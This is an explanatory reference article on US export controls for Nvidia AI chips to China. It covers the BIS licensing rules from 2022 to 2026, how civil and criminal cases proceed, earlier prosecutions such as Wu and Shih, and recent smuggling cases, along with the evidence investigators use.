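# Criminal prosecutions and civil penalties for AI chip export violations

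## What US export law forbids and how a case proceeds

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export its most capable AI chips to China. Shipping them there without one is a civil violation, and doing so knowing it is unlawful is a federal crime. Since 2025, federal prosecutors have charged a series of people with smuggling chips and servers from the American chip designer Nvidia, and several companies have paid large penalties over related semiconductor exports.

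The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to control exports and sets the punishments for violations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and amends them, sometimes with immediate effect. BIS has changed the rules for AI chips almost every year since 2022, so whether a shipment was a violation depends a good deal on its date.

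### Chips, baseboards and servers

The AI chip in these cases is nearly always a graphics processing unit (GPU), which suits training and running AI models because it does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and B200 come up most often. Large models need many GPUs working together, so Nvidia also sells baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs with fast links between them. A server maker adds ordinary processors, memory, network connections and cooling to make a server, a complete computer that fits in a data-centre rack.

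From the start, BIS controlled both high-performance chips and the products that contain them, since a buyer could easily get around a control on loose chips by ordering the same chips already fixed to a board. BIS's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created two classification numbers (ECCNs), the codes in the EAR that decide which controls apply to a product. ECCN 3A090 covers high-performance chips, and 4A090 covers the computers, "electronic assemblies" and components that contain them. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the licence requirement applied to any system with a covered chip inside, including its DGX servers and HGX baseboards. Some servers fall under other ECCNs, for instance because they encrypt data. BIS later added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine more ECCNs to cover such servers, so one classified under 5A992.z can need the same licence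 as one under 4A090.

### The licence rules from 2022 to late 2026

BIS justified the 2022 rule by writing that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to track its own citizens. The rule required a licence to send the chips and computers it covered to China from the United States or a third country, or to transfer them within China. Most applications were subject to a "presumption of denial", which in practice means refusal unless the applicant can show why not. BIS also extended its jurisdiction to certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Otherwise the rule would have missed many of the chips it was meant to control, because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

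A licence can be required because of who will use the goods, as well as where they are going. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations for which exporters need a licence, and in 2022 it tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. It had linked four of them to supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear weapons work. Even ordinary goods can need a licence if the customer is on the list. The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte*, on a settlement over deliveries to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, notes that this applies to EAR99 items, the EAR's residual class of goods with no ECCN of their own. A licence can also depend on the intended use. The 2022 rule required one for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, whoever the customer was. An exporter therefore has to know where the goods will end up, which person or organisation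 will actually use them (the end user) and for what purpose, because a problem with any one of these is enough to trigger the licence requirement.

Under the first version of the chip control, Nvidia lawfully sold the A800 and H800, weaker versions of its chips designed for China, until BIS revised the rule in October 2023 to stop such sales, as Fortune (2023) reported. The revised ECCN uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An A100 does up to 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992 (624 × 8), above the main threshold of 4,800 for data-centre chips. A lower band covers weaker chips with high performance for their size. Export Compliance Daily gave one of its two tests as a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a "performance density"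 (TPP divided by chip area) from 1.6 up to 5.92. The rule was to start on 17 November 2023, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October that it applied at once to the company's data-centre chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

The revision, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also required exporters to get a licence for a further group of countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, though BIS would presume approval for most buyers there. Exporters also now need a licence to supply these chips to a company whose head office or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are for an office in, say, Singapore. The same applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, which the EAR calls Country Group D:5.

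In January 2025 the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and which incorporated the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, and exporters came to doubt whether the older headquarters requirement still applied. A year later, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement dated from November 2023 and had applied all along.

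BIS also tightened some controls and loosened others in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it restricted the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market (*FY2025 BIS Annual Report*). That September it applied its end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed firms, but it then suspended this rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, with the possibility of a longer suspension (BIS, 2025). In January 2026 it loosened the rules for the H200. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to export chips from the United States to China get a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions. The H200 is below both limits, while the newer B200 exceeds them.

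The latest revision, which took effect on 19 November 2026, addresses Chinese companies' practice of renting computing power from data centres abroad that held chips they could not import. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Exporters also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is, or belongs to, an American company and the exporter files certain reports. The rule also formally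 repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. In it, BIS made some assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements that Morrison Foerster's lawyers call contestable.

### One server, two sales

Suppose that in the summer of 2026 an American manufacturer has a server with eight H200s ready to ship, and a cloud company in Shanghai wants it.

To sell the server lawfully, the manufacturer first applies to BIS for a licence. It certifies that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what US customers have received. It describes how the Shanghai company will screen customers, and lists the remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. BIS and other agencies may still refuse the application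 or delay a decision. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, found that licensing had slowed over the previous year and a half. If they grant the licence, the server goes directly from the United States to China, with the Shanghai company named on the papers.

In the unlawful version, a salesman at the same manufacturer sells the server to a trading firm in Kuala Lumpur, knowing that the firm will send it on to Shanghai. The invoice and the export declaration name the Malaysian firm as the end user, though it has no data centre and hardly any business. It is a front company, used to hide the real buyer, and sending the server through Malaysia is known as transshipment. The sale needs a licence because the server is going to China, but nobody applies for one. The papers look fine because a genuine Malaysian buyer would not have needed a licence that summer.

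The salesman has probably broken the law before the crate leaves the warehouse. ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, forbids selling an item "with knowledge that a violation" is about to occur or is intended. It also covers false statements on export documents, attempts and conspiracies, so investigators still have a case if they stop the crate at the airport. If the trading firm were a subsidiary of the Shanghai company, the headquarters requirement would apply even if the server stayed in Malaysia. From 19 November 2026, the Malaysian sale would need a licence in its own right.

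### Who investigates and who prosecutes

BIS both grants the licences and polices them. (It does not always write the rules. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) BIS's investigators work in its Office of Export Enforcement. According to BIS's *Office of Export Enforcement (OEE)* page, they carry firearms, make arrests, execute search warrants and seize goods on their way out of the country. They find cases through export documents, tips from industry and end-use checks, which are visits abroad to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be. The office is small, with nine field offices and agents on loan to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in another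 15 cities.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seldom works alone. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, investigates smuggling and the money behind it. The FBI contributes counterintelligence work, and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service investigates threats to military technology. By 2024 all of these agencies had joined BIS and the Justice Department in a strike force with teams in 17 places. BIS credited the strike force with 26 criminal cases since its start.

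The investigating agencies must leave criminal charges to the Justice Department, which usually brings them through the US attorney for the district (the chief federal prosecutor there) and its National Security Division in Washington. A case in Tampa, Florida, is typical. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists HSI, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and BIS as the investigators, and two prosecutors from the local US attorney's office and one from the National Security Division's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section.

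### The civil and the criminal track

BIS brings civil cases itself, as administrative charges within the Commerce Department. The accused company is entitled to notice and a hearing before BIS imposes a penalty. BIS can fine the company, revoke its licences or bar it from exporting, and it does not have to prove intent. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* (2025) describes a violation caused by a data-entry error, which kept the name of a listed Chinese firm out of the exporter's screening system. BIS still imposed a penalty, but reduced it because the exporter had reported itself and cooperated. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes a breach of the Entity List rule as a strict-liability offence, and acting with "knowledge" of a violation as a separate charge.

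Most companies settle, and BIS then publishes a proposed charging letter, a settlement agreement and an order. The letter contains allegations, which the company admits in some agreements but not in others.

In a criminal case, prosecutors can seek prison, but they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A freight forwarder who carries the Kuala Lumpur server and believes the false papers may face a civil penalty but has not committed a crime. The salesman who helped move the same crate is criminally liable because he knew the export was unlawful. Messages and false labels therefore matter as much in these prosecutions as the hardware, since they help show what each person knew. A company can both plead guilty in court and settle with BIS over the same exports.

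### From complaint to judgment

A federal criminal case often begins with a complaint, an agent's sworn statement of the evidence. A magistrate judge can authorise an arrest if the complaint shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the suspect committed a crime. To go to trial on a serious charge, prosecutors normally need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens of whom at least 12 must agree. The grand jury also applies the probable-cause standard. It hears the prosecution's evidence in secret, with no judge or defence lawyer present. Prosecutors can later replace the indictment with a "superseding" one that adds defendants or charges.

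Complaints and indictments in smuggling cases set out what the government says it can prove. They are persuasive because they quote private messages and count the GPUs crate by crate, but nobody has yet cross-examined a witness or put the quoted messages back into context. The Justice Department ended its own Tampa announcement by noting that an indictment "is merely an allegation". Press releases are weaker evidence still, since officials write them to announce a success.

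Most federal defendants plead guilty. When a defendant agrees to do so early, the charging document is often an "information", which prosecutors file without a grand jury. In a plea agreement, the defendant admits one or more charges, usually along with a written statement of facts, and prosecutors often drop the rest. The judge must check that the plea is voluntary and has a factual basis. An admission is much stronger evidence than an indictment, but it binds only the person who made it. It proves nothing against co-defendants who are still contesting the charges, and any dropped counts remain allegations. The two sides also negotiate the text, so the number of chips in a plea agreement may be a compromise.

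If the case goes to trial, the jury must be unanimous to convict. Jurors return a verdict on each count but do not normally explain which evidence convinced them. An acquittal means the prosecution failed to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The chips may still have gone to China, and BIS can seek a civil penalty for the shipment despite the acquittal.

The judge sentences the defendant after a guilty verdict or plea, often months later. At sentencing, the judge settles disputed facts, such as the value of the goods, by deciding which version is more likely than not, a lower standard of proof than conviction requires. A defendant who has pleaded guilty may wait a long time to be sentenced while cooperating against others. The written judgment records the convictions and the sentence, and any appeal comes after it.

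A criminal case can also lead to forfeiture, in which the government takes the proceeds of a crime or the goods used in it. Under ECRA, a convicted person forfeits the property used in the offence, the gross proceeds and the exported goods. A forfeiture notice in an indictment, such as the Tampa prosecutors' notice that they would seek 50 H200s, is only a request, and ownership doesn't transfer until a court orders it. The government can also bring a civil forfeiture case against the goods directly, without a conviction, so its possession of GPUs does not prove that a court has found anyone guilty.

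## Earlier prosecutions over chips and computers sent to China

Federal prosecutors brought criminal cases over computers sent to China as early as the 1990s. Most of the defendants pleaded guilty, which left the courts little to decide. Two later cases over chips, *United States v. Wu* in Massachusetts and *United States v. Shih* in California, went to trial and then to appeal. The appeal judges had to settle two questions that also arise with AI chips: who decides whether a product is on a control list, and how clear the rules must be before someone can go to prison for breaking them.

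Most of the older cases rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) rather than ECRA. ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act, had lapsed for long periods, and presidents kept the EAR in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA. Prosecutors therefore charged many unlicensed exports as IEEPA violations, which carried up to 20 years in prison, as the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, noted in *US v. Wu* (2013). The older rulings remain useful because IEEPA has the same wilfulness requirement as ECRA and the detailed rules are still in the EAR.

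### Computers in the 1990s

The early cases mostly ended in small fines. New World Transtechnology, a Texas exporter, sent computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in August 1992 without a licence. Commerce agents seized another computer bound for China via Hong Kong. The company pleaded guilty, admitted falsely declaring that it needed no licence, and paid $10,000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (1996), which became BIS in 2002. Lansing Technologies of New York paid the same fine for exporting a vector processor (a unit for fast arithmetic on long lists of numbers) and a data-collection controller, which it shipped after the Commerce Department refused it a licence, the bureau reported. Digital Creations, a New Jersey company, paid $800,000 over one DEC computer, according to the bureau's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Export Control Violations* (1997). None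 of the announcements includes the value of the goods, so it is hard to explain why Digital Creations' fine was 80 times the other two.

A more prominent case never became a prosecution. In February 1997 the Californian computer maker Sun Microsystems exported a server to Hong Kong, and the export declaration named a local company's warehouse as the final recipient. The server went on to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, also called the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese army runs. The Hong Kong buyer needed no US licence. Military users needed one for any computer above 2,000 million theoretical operations a second, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?*, and this one managed about 2,700 million. (Nvidia's A100 does more than 200,000 times as many, though on shorter numbers.)

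The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alleged that Sun's Hong Kong subsidiary caused investigators to be falsely told that the server was for "city electricity". The bureau's *Charging Letter* alleges that a few months later, after a subpoena, a Sun employee changed "Education Only" to "Electricity City" in an end-use letter. The employee presumably wanted the letter to match the earlier statement.

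Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Returns Supercomputer, Adopts New Rules in Advance of Summit* (1997) reported that China asked to return the machine that September, after American protests. BIS did not settle with Sun until December 2003, and Sun neither admitted nor denied the charges. The settlement agreement covered 24 violations, most of them unrelated to Changsha. It set the penalty at $11,000 per violation, then the legal maximum, for a total of $264,000.

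Prosecutors did take another large computer maker, Silicon Graphics, to court. It pleaded guilty in January 2003 to two felonies over computers for a Russian nuclear laboratory and agreed to a $1 million criminal fine, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003). Prosecutors may have treated the two companies differently because of what they could prove each one knew. BIS accused Sun of knowingly breaking the rules over a sale to the Egyptian army, but not over the Changsha server.

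### Parts for radar, missiles and satellites

By the 2000s prosecutors were also charging people who ran small trading companies, often for exporting electronic components for military equipment. Four people ran Manten Electronics in New Jersey, which sold parts for radar and "smart weapons" to Chinese state research institutes. They admitted falsely presenting an American company as the recipient and falsifying the shipping papers. A judge sentenced three of them to 44, 30 and 18 months in prison and the fourth to six months of home confinement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Owners/Operators of New Jersey Company Sentenced* (2006). They also agreed to forfeit $391,337, their revenue from the illegal exports.

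Hong Wei Xian and Li Li, two Chinese executives, tried to buy thousands of memory chips hardened against radiation in space. NBC Washington reported that the Virginia company they approached alerted the authorities, who set up an undercover operation. In their guilty pleas, they admitted knowing that they needed a licence. They had not applied because they would have had to name their customer, China Aerospace, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2011). Law360's *Chinese Execs Get 2 Years For Weapons Smuggling Plot* reported that each was sentenced to two years in prison. Peter Zuccarelli, a Texan who bought more than $1.5 million of similar chips for the Russian and Chinese space programmes, was later sentenced to 46 months, according to Courthouse News' *Tech Smuggler to Russia & China Gets 46 Months*.

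### *United States v. Wu*

Zhen Zhou Wu ran Chitron, an electronics broker in Shenzhen, and his ex-wife, Yufeng Wei, managed its purchasing office in Massachusetts. Between 1996 and 2008 they shipped parts worth tens of millions of dollars to China. At first they sent the parts through freight forwarders in Hong Kong, and later through a one-room Chitron office there with one part-time employee. On the export forms Wei always wrote that the goods needed no licence, and she gave Hong Kong as their final destination.

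There was strong evidence that Wu and Wei knew they were breaking the rules. Wu told an employee that the key was "to avoid submitting end user information" to suppliers. Wei suggested putting a different part number on the papers for one sensitive item. When a new office manager pressed Wu to follow the export rules, Wu replied, "I'm not afraid to go to jail. Are you?" The manager quit the next day.

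In 2010 a jury convicted Wu and Wei of illegal exports, conspiracy and filing false export declarations. Wu was sentenced to 97 months in prison and Wei to 36. The illegal exports involved two kinds of parts, and the appeal depended on the difference between them. Phase shifters, which adjust the timing of radio waves, were allegedly on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods. The other parts, which convert signals between analogue and digital form, were on the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civil and military uses.

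Wu and Wei argued that the Munitions List was unconstitutionally vague because it described categories of goods without naming products. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. The relevant category covered parts designed for military electronics, except those "in normal commercial use". The First Circuit conceded that an ordinary person might not see a tiny microchip as a military item, but it found that these two defendants did have notice. Suppliers had warned Chitron in their paperwork that the phase shifters were under State Department control, and had named the category. Wu advertised himself as an expert in export compliance, and he could have sought an official ruling if he was in doubt. The judges added that the wilfulness requirement protects exporters who make honest mistakes.

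The defendants did better on the question of who decides whether a part is on the list. The State Department did not rule on one of the phase shifters until December 2007, 18 months after the exports. It never formally ruled on the other, but certified to the court before trial that the part was covered. The Commerce Department had put both parts on its own list in 2002, but a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer in 2003 that they belonged under State Department control. The trial judge nevertheless told jurors not to question the State Department's view.

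The First Circuit threw out the phase-shifter convictions. It held that the jury had to decide whether the phase shifters were covered by the list as it stood on the day of export, and that an official could not settle that question afterward.

The convictions over the converters stood, even though the jury should have decided their classification too. The Commerce list covered converters rated to work from −55°C to 125°C, and nobody disputed that these parts met the specification. One could confirm this by comparing the manufacturer's ordering information with the regulation. The main AI chip control looks more like the converter entry than the phase-shifter entry, since it depends largely on a performance figure that a witness can calculate. A defendant can still insist that the jury decide the classification, but will need some reason to doubt the calculation.

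Two other parts of the ruling help prosecutors. Wu and Wei pointed to an exception that let merchants in Hong Kong re-export certain goods to China without a licence. The judges held that it did not cover an American exporter who already intended the goods for China, because the EAR treated that shipment as an export to China from the start. They also upheld the conspiracy conviction, because people can conspire to export a controlled part even if the part turns out not to be controlled. Prosecutors who are unsure of a part's classification can therefore still charge conspiracy.

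In September 2013 the trial court resentenced Wu to 84 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Woman Sentenced For Illegally Exporting Electronics Components*. Wei's new sentence was 23 months.

### *United States v. Shih*

Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked with a company in Chengdu on research for AVIC 607, a Chinese state-owned weapons developer. They needed a factory to make chips that amplify microwave signals. Shih's associate Kiet Mai approached Cree, an American manufacturer, in the name of his own Los Angeles company. Shih filled in Cree's export questionnaire for him and indicated that the chips would stay in the United States. Mai then gave Shih his login for Cree's design website, and Shih passed it to his colleagues in Chengdu, who designed the chips. Cree delivered four wafers to Mai's company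 in December 2013. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Shih* (2023), prosecutors said Shih sent the wafers to China through several intermediaries.

Mai pleaded guilty to smuggling and got 18 months' probation. Shih went to trial in 2019, and the jury convicted him on all 18 counts, which included fraud, tax offences and the illegal export. The trial judge then acquitted him of the illegal export. The export control covered chips "rated for operation" above certain frequencies and power levels, and the judge took "rated" to mean that someone had tested the finished chip. Nobody had tested these chips before they left the country. Shih's first sentence, of 63 months, therefore did not cover the export.

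The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, restored the conviction in 2023. It held that "rated" has its ordinary meaning, which is close to "designed". Under the trial judge's reading, an exporter could design a controlled chip, simulate it, ship it untested and test it on arrival. The trial judge had relied on electrical engineers' testimony, but the appeal judges held that expert witnesses cannot settle what a regulation means. Together with *Wu*, the ruling fairly clearly leaves judges to decide what the words of a control mean and juries to decide whether a product fits them.

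The Ninth Circuit agreed with the First Circuit that the regulations give fair notice. They describe the controlled technology in detail, and the government must prove that the defendant knew the export needed a licence. This knowledge requirement defeats the vagueness argument, but it also gives prosecutors more to prove.

With the export conviction restored, Shih's sentence rose to 85 months. Federal sentencing guidelines, which do not bind judges, start at level 26 if the defendant evaded "national security controls" and usually at level 14 if not. The higher level raised the recommended range from 46–57 months to 97–120. Shih appealed again, arguing that the United States controlled these chips to honour an international agreement, which made the control a matter of foreign policy. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *USA v. Shih* (2024) because BIS listed national security among its reasons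 for controlling the chips, regardless of any other reasons. The ruling does not settle whether level 26 applies when BIS lists only other reasons, such as regional stability.

Prosecutors did not always win these trials. Haoyang Yu, a former engineer at the American chip company Analog Devices, faced charges of illegally exporting controlled technology to Taiwan. In 2022 a Boston jury acquitted him of those charges and convicted him only of possessing a stolen trade secret. He was sentenced to six months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The Intercept (2022) listed a "confounding export control classification" among the government's missteps, though how much it affected the jury's decision is unknown.

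### How the AI chip cases differ

The most obvious change is in the value of the goods. Prosecutors in the AI chip cases allege shipments of servers worth millions of dollars. Manten's owners, by contrast, made less than $400,000 from their illegal exports, and Shih's case concerned four wafers. Chitron's total sales were much larger, but they were spread over more than a decade, and one of the shipments in the indictment was just 60 converters. Computers were also fairly cheap by today's standards. A server and four processor modules that went to a Beijing research centre in 1997 were worth about $175,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Settlement Agreement* with Compaq.

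The goods in AI chip cases are also more ordinary. A seller can probably infer something about the end use from an order for radiation-hardened memory chips. AI servers are standard commercial products that thousands of legitimate businesses buy, so an order for one is much weaker evidence of its end use, and prosecutors depend more on messages and false documents. Prosecutors had plenty of both against Wu and Shih, but the customers' identities were also evidence in those cases, since both men dealt with Chinese military organisations.

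In the AI chip cases the buyers are often trading firms and technology companies, but China's military researchers still want American hardware. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026. A Reuters investigation, summarised in 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (2026), reported both purchases. They were small orders for a chip several years old, much closer in scale to the earlier cases than to the shipments prosecutors now describe.

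## How investigators find a smuggling scheme

An order for AI servers is not suspicious in itself, so investigators look for mismatches, such as a crate whose contents differ from the paperwork or a payment from a company with no declared role in the sale. They can find these at any stage, from the first order to a smuggler's flight home.

### Before the goods leave

The supplier's compliance staff are usually the first people in a position to notice a smuggling scheme. They can ask the buyer to certify in writing who the end user is and that the goods are not going to China, and Nvidia sometimes checks the end user as well. The answers can be useful evidence even if the sale goes ahead, because a buyer who lies has signed a false statement and will find it hard to claim ignorance of the rules later.

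But compliance staff mostly see what the customer shows them, so a customer with a consistent story and a presentable website may well pass their checks. The checks also do little good if the seller's own people are part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. A supplier that becomes suspicious may turn the order down, but the customer can then try elsewhere, and BIS may never hear about it.

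BIS can learn of a scheme from a tip even when the supplier does not report its suspicions. The tip may come from an employee, a competitor or a business partner with inside knowledge of the deal, and may include emails that agents would otherwise need a court order to get. But a tip proves little by itself, because emails can be fake or incomplete and an anonymous informant cannot testify about where they came from. Agents also cannot control whether anyone comes forward. Since 2022, the Treasury has been able to pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, if the case involves certain money-laundering or sanctions laws, including IEEPA. Congress did not include ECRA among those laws, so a tip about smuggled GPUs does not necessarily qualify.

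Export declarations cover far more shipments than suppliers' questions or tips do. Exporters or their freight agents must electronically file a declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more and for anything that needs a licence, according to *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent Tyler Fox's (2025) affidavit in the Texas case. Investigators can search years of declarations for patterns, such as a company that ships GPUs only to freight forwarders.

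A search of declarations works only if the exporter has described the goods honestly. In the Texas case, according to Fox, workers replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with those of SANDKYAN, an apparently fictitious company. The smugglers then declared the GPUs as "adapters" or "contactor controllers", so a search for GPUs would have missed them. The logistics company that stored some of the goods typically received orders with little more than the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions, so its staff could not have checked the description against the order.

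A declaration can also describe the cargo correctly but give a false destination. Before the November 2026 rule, customs officers had no obvious reason to stop a crate of H100s addressed to a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia. They can now at least ask for the licence, or for the exporter's basis for claiming not to need one.

### After the goods leave

Once the goods are abroad, officials can conduct an end-use check by visiting the buyer's stated address. If there is no such company there, the exporter has named a false end user or has at best been careless. The check is good evidence that the paperwork is wrong, but it does not show where the goods went, and by then they are probably out of reach.

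A visit that finds everything in order doesn't rule out smuggling, because the owner can move the servers the following week, and the inspectors may be looking at fakes. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that inspectors saw non-working dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that one defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls.

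American officials have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's help to follow up what they find. A Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that the country's customs service assists American investigations "to the extent our law permits", according to a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025). But almost three weeks after the Super Micro indictment, the United States had not approached Singapore to share information about any involvement of Singaporean companies, according to Singapore's home affairs minister in the ministry's *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026).

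Bank records let investigators compare the company that received the goods with the one that paid for them. If a firm in Singapore takes delivery and a firm in Shenzhen pays, the mismatch is a reason to investigate further. The arrangement may be innocent, since a Chinese company can finance an order for someone else. A bank transfer also does not show what was shipped.

Smugglers can also split up payments. Fox alleged that a Houston company bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs on behalf of a logistics firm in Hong Kong. The company received at least $1.5 million directly from that firm and other money indirectly from Chinese companies, some of it through front companies. An investigator who looked only for transfers from the Hong Kong firm might have found as little as 2.5 per cent of the purchase price.

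Messages on a suspect's phone can show what the suspect knew, which is usually the hardest thing to prove in a criminal export case. Officers at the American border can generally search a traveller's devices without a warrant, though courts disagree about how thorough the search may be. This works only if the suspect enters the country with the phone and has not deleted the messages, so it does not reach a buyer who stays in Shenzhen. Officers also need a reason to pick out one passenger among thousands, so a border search will more often confirm an earlier lead than provide the first one.

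The reason for the stop can later give a defendant grounds to challenge a device search. In November 2026 a federal judge blocked the government from searching data that officers had copied from an immigration lawyer's phone at Boston airport. Rahman, in *Judge Blocks ICE From Searching Immigration Lawyer’s Phone*, reported that the judge found the lawyer would probably not have been searched "except for his protected speech". The case did not involve chips, but defendants in smuggling cases can also challenge device searches.

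### Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang

In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, with violating ECRA, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Their company, ALX Solutions, was founded in 2022, shortly after the first chip controls. The charge covers tens of millions of dollars' worth of exports to China from October 2022 to July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*. Neither the defendants nor ALX had applied for a licence.

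ALX allegedly got its chips by lying to the supplier. Between August 2023 and July 2024 it bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro and declared that the end users were in Singapore and Japan, as Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported. One invoice from 2023, for more than $28.4 million, named a customer in Singapore. American export control officers found that no such company existed at the address, according to Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China*. The court documents conclude from this only that ALX "appears" to have shipped the goods to other end users. That caution is reasonable, because a missing buyer in Singapore does not put the chips in China. (The size of the invoice is puzzling as well. Spread over 200 H100s, it comes to about $140,000 a chip, several times the usual price, so it may have covered other goods or an order that was never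 completed.)

According to export records, ALX sent a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, although ALX had told its supplier that the users were in Singapore and Japan. Prosecutors stress that none of the companies receiving the shipments paid ALX, but this is weaker evidence and means little by itself, because a freight forwarder carries other people's goods and would not normally pay for them.

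Prosecutors also allege that ALX falsely labelled the December 2024 shipment, which contained GPUs that needed a licence for China. Freifeld reported that the pair are also accused of illegally exporting GeForce RTX 4090s, graphics cards that are less specialised than H100s and sold mainly to gamers. BIS did not control the 4090 until it revised its rules in 2023, so prosecutors will have to show when each shipment of these cards left.

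The week before the announcement, agents searched ALX's office and seized Geng's and Yang's phones. The US Department of Justice described messages between the two about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade American export law. If the messages are as clear as that, they fill the largest gap in the case, because they connect the shipments to China and show that the defendants knew about the rules. Without them, Geng and Yang could perhaps argue that their own customers had deceived them. The department's announcement summarised the messages without quoting any, so it is hard to judge how easily they could be read another way.

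Agents arrested Yang on 2 August 2025, and Geng surrendered the same day. A judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang on 12 August and an arraignment, where defendants normally enter a plea, for 11 September. Neither entered a plea at the first hearing. It is unclear whether they have done so since or what their defence is.

### Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English

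In March 2026 prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta with conspiring to smuggle goods and to violate export controls, though the three apparently never obtained any servers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, they began planning in about May 2023 to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them on to China. The complaints do not name the Californian supplier, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* used a model number on a purchase order to identify it as probably Super Micro. Prosecutors have not accused the supplier of wrongdoing in this case.

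In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips. He signed a certificate that they were not destined for China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order. Then, during an email exchange about a compliance review, he asked the supplier to copy Zheng and Kelly. The supplier replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the email. The chip maker, evidently Nvidia, then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The supplier put the order on hold and refunded the money, CRN reported.

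English tried again in April 2024 with another Thai company and another signed certificate, and that deal fell through too.

The reported figures for these orders differ. CRN describes a December 2023 purchase order for 232 servers at $61,788,560, or $266,330 each, which may be part of the $170 million order. The US Department of Justice says the April order was for 500 servers, but CRN says it was for 500 H100s. The difference is large because a single server can hold eight H100s.

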